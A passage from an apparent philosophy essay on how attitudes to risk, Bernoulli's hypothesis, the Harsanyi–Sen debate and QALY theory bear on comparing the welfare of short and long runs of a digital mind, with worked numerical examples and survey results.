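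On her theory, we start with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome, which is guaranteed. We then add each further gain, multiplied not by the probability p of getting at least that much but by r(p), where r is the person's *risk function*. If r(p) = p, the result is the expected utility. If r(p) = p², a gain with a one-half chance gets a weight of only a quarter, and the person is cautious. In Buchak's example, a job at a start-up has a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the 4 of a dull but stable job. With r(p) = p² its value is

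1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10,

and the stable job is clearly better.

Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* calls someone with this risk function Rhoda. Suppose Rhoda is judging for a digital mind whose neutral hour and neutral thirty years are both at 0, whose good hour is at 1 and whose good thirty years is at 10, so R is 10. Prospect A gives a gain of 1 with probability p, which Rhoda values at p². Prospect B gives a gain of 10 with probability 1 − p, which she values at 10 × (1 − p)². These values are equal when p/(1 − p) is the square root of 10, so p is about 0.76. A reader who assumes expected utility theory would infer from this p that R is about 3.16.

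| Risk function | A and B are equally good at | An expected-utility reader takes R to be |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p² (cautious) | about 0.76 | about 3.16 |
| r(p) = p (expected utility) | 10/11, or about 0.91 | 10 |
| r(p) = √p (drawn to risk) | 100/101, or about 0.99 | 100 |

All three judges agree about how good each run is and differ only in how they treat chances. The formula represents that difference as a disagreement about how good the runs are.

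The consistency tests we used for mixed prospects don't detect the error. If R were 3.16, a certain good hour should be as good as a 32% chance of a good thirty years with a neutral run otherwise. Rhoda agrees, because 10 × 0.316² is about 1. The test with an excellent thirty-year run also misses the error. Rhoda considers the good thirty years as good as an even gamble between neutral and excellent only if the excellent run is at 40. The reader takes the excellent run to be twice as far above neutral as the good one and so expects the ratio to double to 6.32, which it does.

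A better test is to find the p at which A and B are equally good and then ask about a coin toss between them. If independence holds, the coin toss is as good as either. Rhoda values A and B at about 0.58 each but the coin toss at only about 0.38, because it leaves a one-half chance of a neutral run. *Rational risk-aversion* (Bottomley and Williamson, 2024) treats such a drop as a serious flaw in Buchak's theory. It defends a rival theory that also departs from expected utility, but on which a coin toss between equally good options is never worse than the options themselves. So a judge can pass this test and still violate independence.

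The neutral levels don't affect R under expected utility theory, but here they also distort the reader's estimate of it. Suppose the thirty years taken to be neutral is really at −12 and the good one at −2, so the gap between them is still 10. Rhoda then finds A and B equally good when p is about 0.953, and the reader takes R to be about 20.5. The worst outcome in A is now a very bad thirty years, and her caution makes her want a higher chance of avoiding it.

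R is still well defined on Buchak's theory. She proves that a sufficiently rich ranking determines a person's risk function, and determines their utilities up to the choice of unit and zero. Two utility differences are equal if they offset the same change elsewhere in gambles that order events the same way from worst to best. Prospects A and B order events differently, because getting a short run is the good case in A and the bad case in B. But if we learn the judge's risk function from other gambles, and the neutral runs are level, we can calculate R as r(p)/r(1 − p) instead of p/(1 − p). For Rhoda that gives 0.577/0.0577, which is 10 again.

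### Must a judge satisfy independence?

The main argument for independence is that only one outcome will happen. Rhoda values a certain good hour at 1 and a 30% chance of a good thirty years, with a neutral run otherwise, at 0.9, so she considers the hour better. Suppose we first toss a coin. If it lands heads, the mind gets a good thirty years, and if it lands tails, the mind gets either the hour or the gamble, whichever we picked. Heads gives the same result either way, so it seems only tails should count, and on tails Rhoda considers the hour better. Yet she values the whole prospect at 3.25 with the hour and about 4.2 with the gamble, because she gives more weight to raising the chance of a good thirty years from 50% to 65% than to raising it from zero to 30%.

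Buchak replies that the outcomes keep their value, but how much each contributes to a prospect can depend on the other possible outcomes. One person may care most about what is guaranteed and another about what happens if things go well, and she sees no reason why both should weigh gains exactly by their probabilities. It seems that someone could want a good minimum for a mind without misjudging how good an hour or thirty years would be.

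Another influential argument, described in the lecture notes *Risk*, is that people who violate the axioms will make plainly bad choices in some decisions made in stages. Before the coin toss, Rhoda wants to take the gamble if the coin lands tails. Once it has landed tails, she wants the hour instead. She would therefore accept a slightly lower overall chance of a good thirty years, say 64% instead of 65%, to stop herself from changing her mind. Buchak answers that Rhoda can predict her later choice and plan around it, or make a plan and stick to it. The philosopher Rachael Briggs argues that planning around later choices doesn't solve the problem. The dispute bears only indirectly on R, since an operator may make a single choice, and ranking what is better for a mind isn't making a choice.

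The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends expected utility theory on grounds of accuracy. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and another pays 100 on tails. Rhoda values each at 25, while each is worth 50 under expected utility theory. One bet will turn out to be worth 100 and the other nothing, so however the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 6,250 for Rhoda's values and 5,000 for the expected utility values. This matters if the value of a prospect is an estimate of the welfare the mind will get. Buchak points out that the result depends on counting large errors disproportionately, and that it doesn't show that Rhoda will ever choose a bet that pays less however the coin lands.

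Pettigrew also suggests that we can keep expected utility theory by redescribing outcomes to include the gamble in which they occur. Then, when A and B are equally good for Rhoda, the good hour in A has a utility of about 0.76 and the good thirty years in B about 2.4. Their ratio is 3.16, as the formula requires. But the same thirty years has a utility of 10 when it is certain, so its utility depends on the gamble, and the ratio compares the two runs only as they occur in A and B.

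Redescription is more plausible when the gamble affects the life itself. Some people explain Allais's example by regret, since winning nothing feels worse to somebody who has turned down a sure $2,400. A mind that learned it had narrowly missed a good thirty years might feel the same regret, which would make its hour worse. If nobody tells the mind about the gamble, its hour is the same whichever prospect the operator chose, and regret gives us no reason to assign that hour two different utilities.

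## When does expected utility measure the amount of welfare?

If a judge satisfies all four axioms, even for prospects that mix short and long runs, then p/(1 − p) is the correct ratio of the two gains in utility. It is also the ratio of the two gains in *welfare* only if equal gains in utility are equal gains in welfare, which the axioms don't guarantee.

### One ranking, several welfare scales

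Suppose both neutral runs have a welfare of 0, the good hour has 1 and the good thirty years have 10, so R is 10. The judge is cautious about welfare itself, and for her the utility of a run is the square root of its welfare. The good hour then has a utility of 1 and the good thirty years about 3.16. Prospects A and B are equally good when p × 1 = (1 − p) × 3.16, so p is about 0.76, and calculating R from p gives about 3.16 instead of 10.

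Rhoda, the judge with risk-weighted utility, also got 0.76 for the same four runs. She values a probability p of a gain x, with a neutral run otherwise, at p² × x, which is the square of p × √x. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so she and the square-root judge rank all gambles of this kind the same way.

A coin toss between A and B reveals that Rhoda violates an axiom, but the square-root judge finds the toss as good as either prospect and violates none. The square-root judge ranks prospects exactly as someone would who isn't cautious at all and thinks the good thirty years has a welfare of 3.16. Other combinations of caution and welfare fit the same ranking.

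| Utility of a run | Attitude to risk in welfare | Welfare of the good thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare squared | Drawn to risk | 1.78 |
| Welfare | Neutral | 3.16 |
| Square root of welfare | Cautious | 10 |
| Cube root of welfare | Very cautious | 31.6 |

In every row the good hour has a welfare of 1, the good thirty years has a utility of 3.16, and p is 0.76. We could add a row for any link between welfare and utility on which utility rises whenever welfare does. Observing more gambles wouldn't help us identify the link, because gambles only give us information about utility.

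*Welfare vs. Utility* (Dietrich 2026) describes the same problem for money. Suppose someone's utility rises more and more slowly as she gets richer. This could be because each extra dollar adds less welfare than the one before, because she dislikes risks to her welfare, or both. If she dislikes those risks strongly enough, each dollar could even add *more* welfare than the one before. *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta 2025) likewise treats the value of extra money as only one influence on how people respond to risk, alongside their attitude to "pure risk".

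The link also matters when we compare different improvements to the same run. For the square-root judge, raising the welfare of the thirty years from 0 to 10 adds 3.16 to their utility, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds only 1.31. If we read utility as welfare, we will conclude that the first improvement added more than twice as much welfare as the second, although each added 10.

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

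Only the neutral row of the table satisfies Bernoulli's hypothesis, which ranks prospects by their expected welfare. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should maximise their expected welfare rather than their expected wealth. His proposal explains why a poor person may reasonably turn down a gamble with a higher average payout, since the first few thousand matter more to her than the next few thousand. But it rules out caution about welfare itself. Under the hypothesis, an even chance of a neutral run or a run with a welfare of 10 must be as good as a certain run with a welfare of 5. The square-root judge thinks it is only as good as a certain run with a welfare of 2.5.

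Dietrich credits Bernoulli with treating welfare, rather than money, as the thing at risk, but objects that he kept a neutral attitude to that risk. Other attitudes seem permissible too. Someone choosing for a digital mind might care more about protecting it from a dull thirty years than about giving it a wonderful thirty years, while agreeing with everybody else about how good each would be.

The best-known defence of the hypothesis comes from John Broome, who named it. He doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of *how much* better one thing is than another, as opposed to which is better. If he is right, we can't assume that the judge already has a scale of amounts and then check whether her gambles agree with it. The best meaning we can give to the size of a difference may be the weight it gets against other differences in a gamble. A judge who calls the good thirty years ten times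 as good as the good hour, but gives it only 3.16 times the weight in a gamble, would then have to explain what she means by "ten times".

### Harsanyi, Sen and Weymark

The economist John Harsanyi argued that how good things are overall is a sum of individual utilities, and took this as a defence of utilitarianism, which adds up welfare. In the 1970s, Amartya Sen replied that these utilities come from rankings of gambles, and that people who talk about welfare need not mean utilities of that kind. John Weymark later developed the objection. If we square everyone's utilities, the new numbers still correctly rank outcomes that involve no risk. We can no longer rank gambles by simply averaging the numbers, but it isn't clear why a measure of welfare should have to let us do that.

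Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* quotes an exchange in which Harsanyi and Sen seem to talk past each other. Harsanyi complained that Sen would let policy depend on these utilities but refuse to call them welfare, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen imagined a conversation in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers could stand for if they don't come from gambles. The other answers that they reflect his views, reached by introspection, about levels of welfare and the gaps between them.

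Pivato illustrates Sen's objection with two people who would get the same welfare from every outcome but have different utilities, because Juan enjoys the thrill of gambling and it gives Sue anxiety attacks. A critic could answer that thrills and anxiety are part of a person's welfare, so the outcomes differ. That answer doesn't work for a digital mind that never hears about the gamble. If a judge is cautious on its behalf, her caution doesn't affect how the run feels, so we can't count it as part of the outcome.

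Pivato considers the reply that society should respect people's attitudes to risk, since it would be paternalistic to take risks on their behalf that they wouldn't take themselves. But he sees two difficulties. First, the utilities mix these attitudes with welfare, so adding the utilities up may be the wrong way to respect them. Second, it is unclear why attitudes to risk should matter when nothing is at risk. Suppose an operator can, with certainty, improve either five hour-long runs or one thirty-year run from neutral to good. If welfare adds up across runs, improving the five short runs adds more welfare when R is 3.16, and improving the long run adds more when R is 10. The choice involves no risk, but if R comes from utilities, using those of a more cautious judge may reverse it.

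Pivato's own solution is to have each person appoint an imaginary delegate who wants what that person wants but is neutral to risk. The delegates' utilities then equal the people's welfare. We could likewise insist on a risk-neutral judge for prospects A and B, who would correctly find them equally good at p = 10/11. But we can't identify such a judge unless we already know how much welfare she thinks the runs contain, because a judge who answers 10/11 may be neutral and think that R is 10, or cautious and think that R is 100. Pivato allows that we might define someone's attitude to risk as the gap between her utility and her welfare. That makes the delegate neutral by definition but doesn't help us recognise a neutral judge.

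### Does a definition change the subject?

Greaves thinks that Harsanyi and Sen disagreed about the meaning of a word. Harsanyi may have assumed that a concept needs a measurement procedure to mean anything, in which case welfare apart from gambles means nothing. Sen seems to have taken the amount of welfare as a basic notion that we can know by introspection. Greaves rejects both standards. Physicists can't define mass by a measurement without relying on other theoretical notions such as force, but nobody concludes that mass is meaningless. Feeling strongly that a question has an answer isn't enough either. Someone could insist on knowing whether the prime minister's house is "blorg", a word that nobody has used before, but they couldn't find the answer by introspection.

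She proposes instead that the meaning of "welfare" was partly indeterminate before decision theory. She compares this to people storing cubic packages, one of whom asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the edges, the faces or the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't decide between them. Our table has the same structure. If one cube's edges are 3.16 times as long as another's, its faces have ten times the area and its volume is 31.6 times as large. There is no point asking which of these figures is *the* ratio of the cubes' sizes until somebody chooses what "size" means.

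If the word "welfare" is indeterminate in this way, Harsanyi could make it more precise by stipulating that differences in welfare are proportional to differences in utility. Greaves distinguishes this from changing the subject, as a government would if it redefined "the eradication of poverty" as owning a powerful particle accelerator. A legitimate stipulation only decides cases that the word's existing meaning left open. She tentatively concludes that "welfare" either already agreed with utility or was indeterminate between utility and something else. Her main reason is that utilities come from judgements about what is better, so they have at least some connection to how much a change matters, whereas a physical quantity in the brain might have none.

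Whether the stipulation is legitimate for runs seems to depend on what the judge already believes. Suppose she is sure that each of the 262,980 hours in a good thirty years adds as much welfare as the good hour does. She is cautious, and her utilities are the square roots of welfare, so she finds A and B equally good at about p = 513/514. If we define welfare by her utilities, the good thirty years is worth about 513 good hours. She believes it is worth 262,980, so our definition doesn't capture what she means by welfare. Greaves could reply that a word's meaning depends on how a whole community uses it, not on one person's confidence. That seems right about English, but it doesn't make this judge's question meaningless.

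Another judge may have only a rough sense that thirty years contain more welfare than an hour, so the definition doesn't conflict with anything she believes. It gives R a value, but that value reflects only how she weighs the two gains when the outcome depends on chance, and she may reasonably decline to use it for choices that involve no risk.

### When caution depends on length

Testing Bernoulli's hypothesis on hour-long runs wouldn't tell us whether it holds for longer ones. Suppose that no hour can have a welfare above 1, while thirty years can have much more. A judge's utility might equal welfare up to 1 and the square root of welfare above that. She is then cautious only about welfare above 1, which only long runs can reach. She satisfies every axiom and treats risks among hours exactly as Bernoulli's hypothesis requires, so we would find nothing wrong even if we had an independent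 measure of welfare for hours. But the good thirty years still has a welfare of 10 and a utility of 3.16, and we would still misread R.

The mind's attitude to risk may vary between runs too, not just the judge's. A mind might grow cautious over thirty years, or an engineer might have made its long-running version more cautious from the start. Should a judge who ranks prospects for the mind adopt its attitude to risk in each kind of run? *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2009) examines the corresponding question for people. Harsanyi's observer faces one lottery over who she will be and another over what will happen to everyone. The paper keeps his assumption that she adopts the preferences of each person she imagines being, including preferences over gambles. It requires each person's preferences to satisfy independence for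 lotteries over outcomes, and the observer's to satisfy it for lotteries over identities, but it doesn't require independence for lotteries that mix the two. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the observer can apply a separate increasing function to each person's utility before adding up the results.

We can replace the two people with the two lengths of run. The value of a prospect to the judge is then

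V = p × f(U_short) + (1 − p) × g(U_long),

where p is the chance of the short run and U_short and U_long are the expected utilities of the two runs, calculated with the mind's own attitude to risk in each. The functions f and g convert these into the judge's assessment of how well off the mind is. Prospects A and B fit this scheme well, because the chance of each length is the same in both and they differ only in which run the operator has improved.

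Suppose that the mind is risk-neutral in an hour-long run, so U_short is its expected welfare there, but risk-averse in a thirty-year run, where its utility is the square root of welfare. The judge assesses runs whose outcome is certain by their welfare, so f leaves short-run utility unchanged and g squares long-run utility. An exquisite hour and a faintly pleasant thirty years each have a welfare of 4. In each case, the mind has an even chance of getting that run or a neutral one of the same length, with a welfare of 0. If the risk falls within the hour, V is 2. If it falls within the thirty years, the expected utility is half of 2, or 1, and V is also 1. The judge therefore prefers the risk to fall within the hour, although the chances are the same and the outcomes are equally good.

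Full independence rules this preference out, because it implies that replacing a gamble's outcomes with equally good ones can't change how good the gamble is. Grant and colleagues prove that an observer can use the same conversion for everyone only if she doesn't care which person faces such a risk. We can therefore use one utility function for runs lasting hours and runs lasting decades only if we assume that it doesn't matter which run carries the risk. This assumption is easier to accept for a mind that never learns of the gamble than for two people who have to live with theirs. But a judge who thinks she should respect the mind's own caution has a reason to reject it.

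Within this scheme, an excellent thirty-year run can reveal the difference. If the good thirty-year run has a welfare of 10 and the excellent one has a welfare of 40, the mind finds the good run as good as an even gamble between a neutral run and the excellent one, since √40 is twice √10. On a single utility function, replacing the good run with the excellent one in prospect B should therefore double the ratio. Instead, the ratio quadruples, from 10 to 40, because the judge uses her own assessments to compare runs of different lengths but the mind's caution to evaluate the gamble within the thirty years.

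We can't learn what f and g are from gambles among hours and gambles among decades. We learn more from prospects A and B, because they let us measure the judge's assessments of both runs in one unit. But if she is also cautious about which *length* the mind gets, these assessments may again be square roots of welfare, or some other function of it. To put welfare itself on a common scale, we need evidence that doesn't come from gambles, or an assumption in its place.

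### Evidence from outside gambles

The most direct approach is to ask a judge to compare differences in welfare. We could show her a series of thirty-year runs, each slightly better than the one before, and ask her to pick the run that is better than the neutral thirty years by as much as a good hour is better than a neutral one. She then picks the run that is better than that one by the same amount, and repeats this until she reaches the good thirty years. If that takes ten equal steps, R is 10, whatever she thinks of prospects A and B.

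We could then compare the steps with her utilities. If utility is 1 after one step, 2 after four and 3 after nine, it is the square root of welfare. If it rises by the same amount at every step, she treats risk as Bernoulli's hypothesis requires. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, builds a measure of lifetime well-being from judgements about differences in well-being and judgements about lotteries. He treats the two separately and links them with what he calls the Bernoulli axiom. If a judge's two sets of answers disagree, as in the square-root case, either one set is mistaken or the axiom is false for her.

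Greaves would ask what the judge is comparing when she calls two steps equal. Philippe Mongin and Marc Fleurbaey answered Sen's objection by adding a separate measure of welfare to the mathematics and requiring it to agree with utility. Greaves replies that the added measure is uninterpreted mathematics unless we already know what it stands for. The judge may decide that two steps are equal by imagining a coin toss between them, in which case we have measured her utilities again. We would have better reason to believe in a separate quantity if her answers about differences stayed the same when we varied the questions, and disagreed with her choices between gambles in a regular way.

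Dietrich tries to recover welfare by making an assumption about risk instead of asking about differences. He assumes that if every possible level of welfare in a gamble rises by the same amount, the certain level that is equally good rises by that amount too. For example, if an even chance of 1 or 2 is as good as a certain 1.4, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as a certain 2.4. This allows any degree of caution, as long as it is the same at every level of welfare. The square-root judge violates this assumption. She finds an even chance of 0 or 4 as good as a certain 1, so adding 5 to both outcomes should make the gamble as good as a certain 6, but she finds it as good as about 6.85.

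The assumption rules out some links between utility and welfare but still allows many. Under it, each unit of welfare adds a fixed proportion of the utility that the previous unit added. If that proportion is 100%, the good thirty years in our example have a welfare of 3.16. If it is about 69.2%, their welfare is 10, and if it is 68.5%, nearly 15. Dietrich accepts that we must still fix the degree of caution, as well as the unit and the zero. A small error in the degree of caution can change R a great deal. The assumption also rules out a judge who is neutral about hours but cautious about decades. This would make hours and decades easier to compare, but whether anyone's caution is that constant is part of what we wanted to find out.

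Greaves lists other ways to fix a scale. If welfare at a moment consists in how happy someone is, and happiness has only finitely many degrees, we could measure the gap between two degrees by counting the steps between them. She considers this assumption of finitely many degrees highly doubtful for people. It is much safer for a program, which has finitely many states if its memory is finite. But the number of steps may have little to do with how much a difference matters. Many computers store numbers in a format with as many values between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4. If the strength of a pleasure matched a number stored in this format, counting steps would make the rise from 1 to 2 exactly as important as the rise from 2 to 4.

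We might instead measure happiness by whatever physical quantity it turns out to depend on. Greaves's example is the number of neurons of a certain type that fire per second. For a simulated brain, we would have to choose between counting firings per second and counting them per step of the simulation, which reopens the dispute about speed.

Greaves's remaining suggestion uses the mathematics of gambles without the risk. An expected utility is a sum over possible outcomes, and it works because what happens in one outcome doesn't affect the value of another. If the parts of a good life, such as health and education, contributed to its value independently, rankings of whole lives could fix a scale in the same way. Greaves doubts that they do. A run also has parts in time, and if the value of what happens in one hour never depends on what happens in another, we could build a scale from rankings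 of whole runs alone.

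## When is the welfare of a run the sum of the welfare of its moments?

A run of thirty good years at the same speed as the good hour has 262,980 times as many steps. Clock time and steps increase in the same proportion, so the dispute about speed doesn't arise, and the longer run contains more experience. If each of its hours is as good as the good hour, the obvious estimate of R is 262,980, and we could calculate it without asking anyone about prospects. That estimate relies on *separability of times*, the assumption that the value of what happens at some times doesn't depend on what happens at others. It also relies on assumptions about risk, how much each hour counts and where zero lies.

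### From independent hours to a sum

In *The value of living longer*, Broome calls value separable between times if we can value how things are at each time without looking at any other time, and if these values together determine the value of the whole. He has a country's population in mind, but we can apply the definition to a single run. The welfare of runs is separable in this sense if one judge could score each hour without seeing the rest, and a second judge could then rank whole runs correctly from the scores alone.

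The second judge need not add the scores, and might multiply them if they are all positive. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that separability is the real structural assumption behind adding values, and that it has nothing to do with numbers. The economist Gérard Debreu began a line of theorems that show what separability implies. If it holds for every group of hours, not just for single hours, then under a few technical conditions some sum of hourly scores ranks the runs correctly. But the square root of that sum ranks them in the same order, and so does any other increasing function of it.

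Expected utility theory removes this freedom if we also apply separability to prospects. For example, two prospects for a two-hour run might each depend on a coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect C | both hours good | both hours neutral |
| Prospect D | first hour good, second neutral | first hour neutral, second good |

Each hour has an even chance of being good in both prospects. If all that matters is how each hour is likely to go, C and D are equally good, so

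u(good, good) + u(neutral, neutral) = u(good, neutral) + u(neutral, good).

Moving two terms across gives

u(good, good) − u(good, neutral) = u(neutral, good) − u(neutral, neutral).

Making the second hour good therefore adds the same utility whether the first hour was good or neutral, which is what it means for utility to be a sum.

Harsanyi's theorem, applied to hours instead of people, gives conditions under which the welfare of a run is the sum of the welfare of its moments. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, the original theorem assumes that the moral ranking of prospects depends only on how they rank for each individual, and that all these rankings satisfy expected utility theory. One prospect is then better than another exactly when the sum of its individual utilities is higher. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian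 Rewards* (2023) compares the theorem with Debreu's approach, which allows any increasing function of the sum, and notes that expected utility theory makes the function linear. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, extends Harsanyi's reasoning from people to times. If a life's goodness is made up of the good at each time in it, the utilities that rank prospects also determine how much the good at one time counts against the good at another. Broome takes this as support for Bernoulli's hypothesis.

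The square-root judge, who is cautious about welfare, can resist the argument. When outcomes are certain, she ranks runs by their total welfare, so hours are separable for her. But she values prospect C at half the square root of 2, or about 0.71, and prospect D at 1. She prefers D because it guarantees the mind one good hour. One mind lives through both hours, and it seems reasonable to want at least one of them to be good for it. If the hours were two people, neither would have a reason to prefer D, since each would have the same chance in C as in D. But hours, unlike people, have no interests of their own. So anyone who already doubted Bernoulli's hypothesis can also doubt that only the chances for each hour matter.

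In *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) finds the arguments for adding welfare within a life much less convincing than those for adding it across people. He still recommends adding within a life as a default theory until someone gives a good reason to depart from it.

Even if utility is a sum, the moments may have different weights. If each year counts 3% less than the year before, thirty equally good years are worth about 20 times as much as the first year alone. Times are still separable, because what a year adds depends on its date but not on what happens in other years.

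The theorem also covers only outcomes that share the same hours. An hour-long run stops while the longer run continues, so we need a value for the hours in which the mind isn't running. According to Cullity's (2005) review of Broome's *Weighing Lives*, Broome sets zero at the level at which continuing to live is neither better nor worse. If hours in which the mind isn't running also count as zero, we can compare runs of any length. But the effect of misplacing the zero grows with the length of the run. Suppose that the good hour scores 1 and the dull hour, which we took to be neutral, really scores −0.01. R doesn't change, but the dull thirty years score about −2,630 and are as bad for the mind as 2,630 good hours are good.

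### Length of life in health economics

The closest existing theory comes from health economics, which measures the benefit of a treatment in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness counts as a fraction, called the weight of that health state. In *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980) considered patients with coronary artery disease or chronic kidney disease, whose choice of treatment may depend on how they trade length of life against health. They identified three conditions under which expected QALYs represent a patient's preferences between gambles, provided that her health stays constant until death and her preferences satisfy expected utility theory.

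One condition, *utility independence*, requires that how someone ranks gambles over her health, with the length of her life fixed, does not depend on that length, and that how she ranks gambles over length does not depend on her health. *Constant proportional trade-off* requires that if she would give up a fifth of ten years to be healthy for the rest, she would also give up a fifth of thirty years. *Risk neutrality* over length of life requires that, in any given state of health, an even chance of twenty years or none is as good to her as ten years for certain.

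Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, found a much shorter route. Given expected utility theory, risk neutrality makes the graph of utility against years a straight line for each health state Q:

U(Q, T) = C(Q) + V(Q) × T,

where T is the number of years, C(Q) is the height at which the line starts and V(Q) is its slope. They add only that all health states are equivalent for someone who lives zero years in them. All the lines must then start at the same height. We can set that height at zero, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, and the result is

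U(Q, T) = V(Q) × T.

Utility independence and constant proportional trade-off both follow from this formula, so there is no need to assume them separately.

We can apply the derivation to runs by reading Q as a steady level of momentary welfare and T as the run's length at a fixed speed. The condition about zero years seems as plausible for programs as for patients, since if a program never takes a step, it can't matter how pleasant its run would have been. The remaining question is whether the judge is neutral about length. If she thinks an even chance of thirty good years or no run is exactly as good as fifteen good years, and judges every other length and level of welfare in the same way, R is 262,980.

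This derivation doesn't use separability of times, because it covers only runs whose quality never changes. So it doesn't show whether fifteen wonderful years followed by fifteen dull ones are worth the sum of the two halves. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that researchers who value changing health usually also assume separability, partly because it lets them use simpler models of how patients move between health states.

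Suppose that someone considers ten years with a chronic illness as good as eight healthy years. The weight of the illness is then 0.8. Suppose also that she is not risk-neutral, and that her utility is

(weight × years) to the power 0.7.

Doctors could also measure the weight with a *standard gamble*, in which she chooses between ten years with the illness and a treatment that gives her ten healthy years with probability p and otherwise kills her immediately. The two options are equally good for her when p is 0.8 to the power 0.7, or about 0.86. The gamble therefore gives a weight of about 0.86, while asking her to trade years gives 0.8. An even chance of twenty healthy years or immediate death is worth about 7.4 healthy years to her, although it gives her ten on average.

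If a judge valued runs by the same curve, R would be 262,980 to the power 0.7, or about 6,200, less than a fortieth of the simple estimate. As with money, we can't tell from the curve alone whether later hours add less welfare or the judge is cautious about the total. Asking her to trade years for quality, which involves no risk, wouldn't settle this, because she would make the same trades if her utility were weight × years.

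### Testing the conditions on people

Bleichrodt and colleagues report that studies generally find people are not risk-neutral about the length of their lives. They suggest that giving later years less weight could make QALYs more realistic. Someone who is risk-neutral about these discounted years is risk-averse about ordinary years, as most people are when they choose.

In *The Validity of QALYs*, Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested the other two conditions on 80 students in Stockholm and 92 in Rotterdam. The students imagined living for ten or thirty years with back pain or rheumatism, in a milder or a more severe form. For each case, they said how many healthy years would be equally good. They also said how high the chance of full health would have to be for them to accept a treatment that would otherwise kill them immediately. They could give a range if they found it hard to choose one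 answer.

When the students traded years, length made almost no difference to the weight they gave an illness. In one half of the sample, the average weight of the milder illness was 0.79 over ten years and 0.78 over thirty. When the same students gambled, its weight fell from 0.90 over ten years to 0.85 over thirty, which violates utility independence. The more severe illness showed the same pattern in the other half of the sample. Risk neutrality implies utility independence, so this drop also counts against risk neutrality.

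The individual results depend heavily on how one treats imprecision. Many students marked no range, so Bleichrodt and Johannesson assigned them one based on the typical width of the ranges others marked.

| Students who satisfied | Exact answers only | Allowing for ranges that students marked | Also assigning ranges to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant proportional trade-off | 23% | 37% | 90% |
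| Utility independence | 13% | 18% | 76% |
| Both | 6% | 10.5% | 69% |

The high figures in the last column therefore depend mostly on ranges that the students never gave. People who had never thought about such choices were plausibly less certain than their answers suggest, but the assigned ranges also make real violations harder to detect. Another worry about the trades is that a student who finds the question difficult may just name the same percentage each time. Bleichrodt and Johannesson checked for this by comparing students who had answered about different lengths first, and found no sign of it, though these comparisons had less statistical power.

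*Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* drops the assumption of proportional trade-offs and uses a much larger online survey to look for another relation between length and value. Each of the 5,367 respondents made 30 to 40 choices between a longer life with health problems and a shorter one without them.

All of this evidence is about human choices rather than digital minds. A student who refuses to risk immediate death may be thinking of her parents or of plans she has already made, neither of which need matter to a mind that an operator is about to start. Trade-offs over ten and thirty years are also a poor guide to a run of an hour. Bleichrodt and Johannesson mention earlier studies in which people facing a short life wouldn't give up any of it for better health.

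We can see how poor by fitting a power curve to the average weights for the milder illness. The ten-year answers imply an exponent of about 0.47, and the thirty-year answers imply about 0.66. If we applied these curves to runs, R would be about 350 on the first and 3,800 on the second. (Averages conceal differences between students, so the exponents are rough.)

### Boredom, projects and the order of events

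Separability of times, in the sense we need, is the claim that once we know how well off you are at each time, we need to know nothing else about how the times fit together. Boredom does not refute this. A mind that plays the same game for thirty years will probably get bored, so what it did in the first hour affects how much it enjoys the hundredth, but that effect is already included in how well off it is in the hundredth hour. Broome distinguishes separability from the claim that what happens to you at one time makes no difference to how much you benefit from something at another. That claim is false, since your education affects what you get from a book, and the benefit of a tetanus injection depends on when you had the last one.

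The welfare of a run can be the sum of the welfare of its moments even if the mind gets bored. Suppose the first hour of the game has a welfare of 1 and each later hour has 10% less than the one before. The total never exceeds 10, however long the run lasts. Adding up the hours still gives the right welfare for the run, but multiplying the first hour's welfare by the run's 262,980 hours would overstate it.

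Now suppose that an engineer has designed the mind to enjoy the game as much as ever while remembering every earlier round. Someone who thinks the ten-thousandth round is worth less than the first, although it is just as pleasant, does reject separability. *The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion*, a forum post, usually values a history of the universe by adding up its moments of experience, but allows that moments may interact, so that repetitive experiences might not count fully.

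Projects create a harder problem. Suppose a mind works on a proof for nine hours and completes it in the tenth. If the operator stops the program after nine hours, those hours feel exactly as they would have in the complete run. Yet many people think that completing the proof makes the run better by more than the pleasure of the last hour. If we assign this extra value to the first nine hours, their value depends on what happens in the tenth. If we assign it to the tenth hour, the value of that hour depends on the nine before it, because writing the last line of a proof is no achievement if nobody has found the rest.

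Cullity describes a reply from Broome, who suggests that finishing a project may make it true that the work was good for you all along. Cullity tests this on Nelson Mandela, who was badly off in prison on Robben Island but whose whole life seems to have gone better *for him* because he triumphed over that adversity. To keep treating the welfare of a life as the sum of the welfare of its moments, Broome might have to hold that being in prison was good for Mandela at the time, which is hard to accept. Cullity also suspects that this reverses the calculation, because we would be using our view of the whole life to decide how good its parts were. That objection seems especially serious for runs, because we hoped to work out the welfare of thirty years from the welfare of each hour, and we can't if we have to know the value of the thirty years before we can score the hours.

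The order of good and bad times may matter too. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that a good life isn't just a string of good years. Suppose one run has hourly scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another has 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both add up to 20, but many people would prefer the run that improves. This preference alone doesn't refute separability, because a sum that gives later hours more weight can also favor the improving run. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the improving run scores 60 and the declining one 40.

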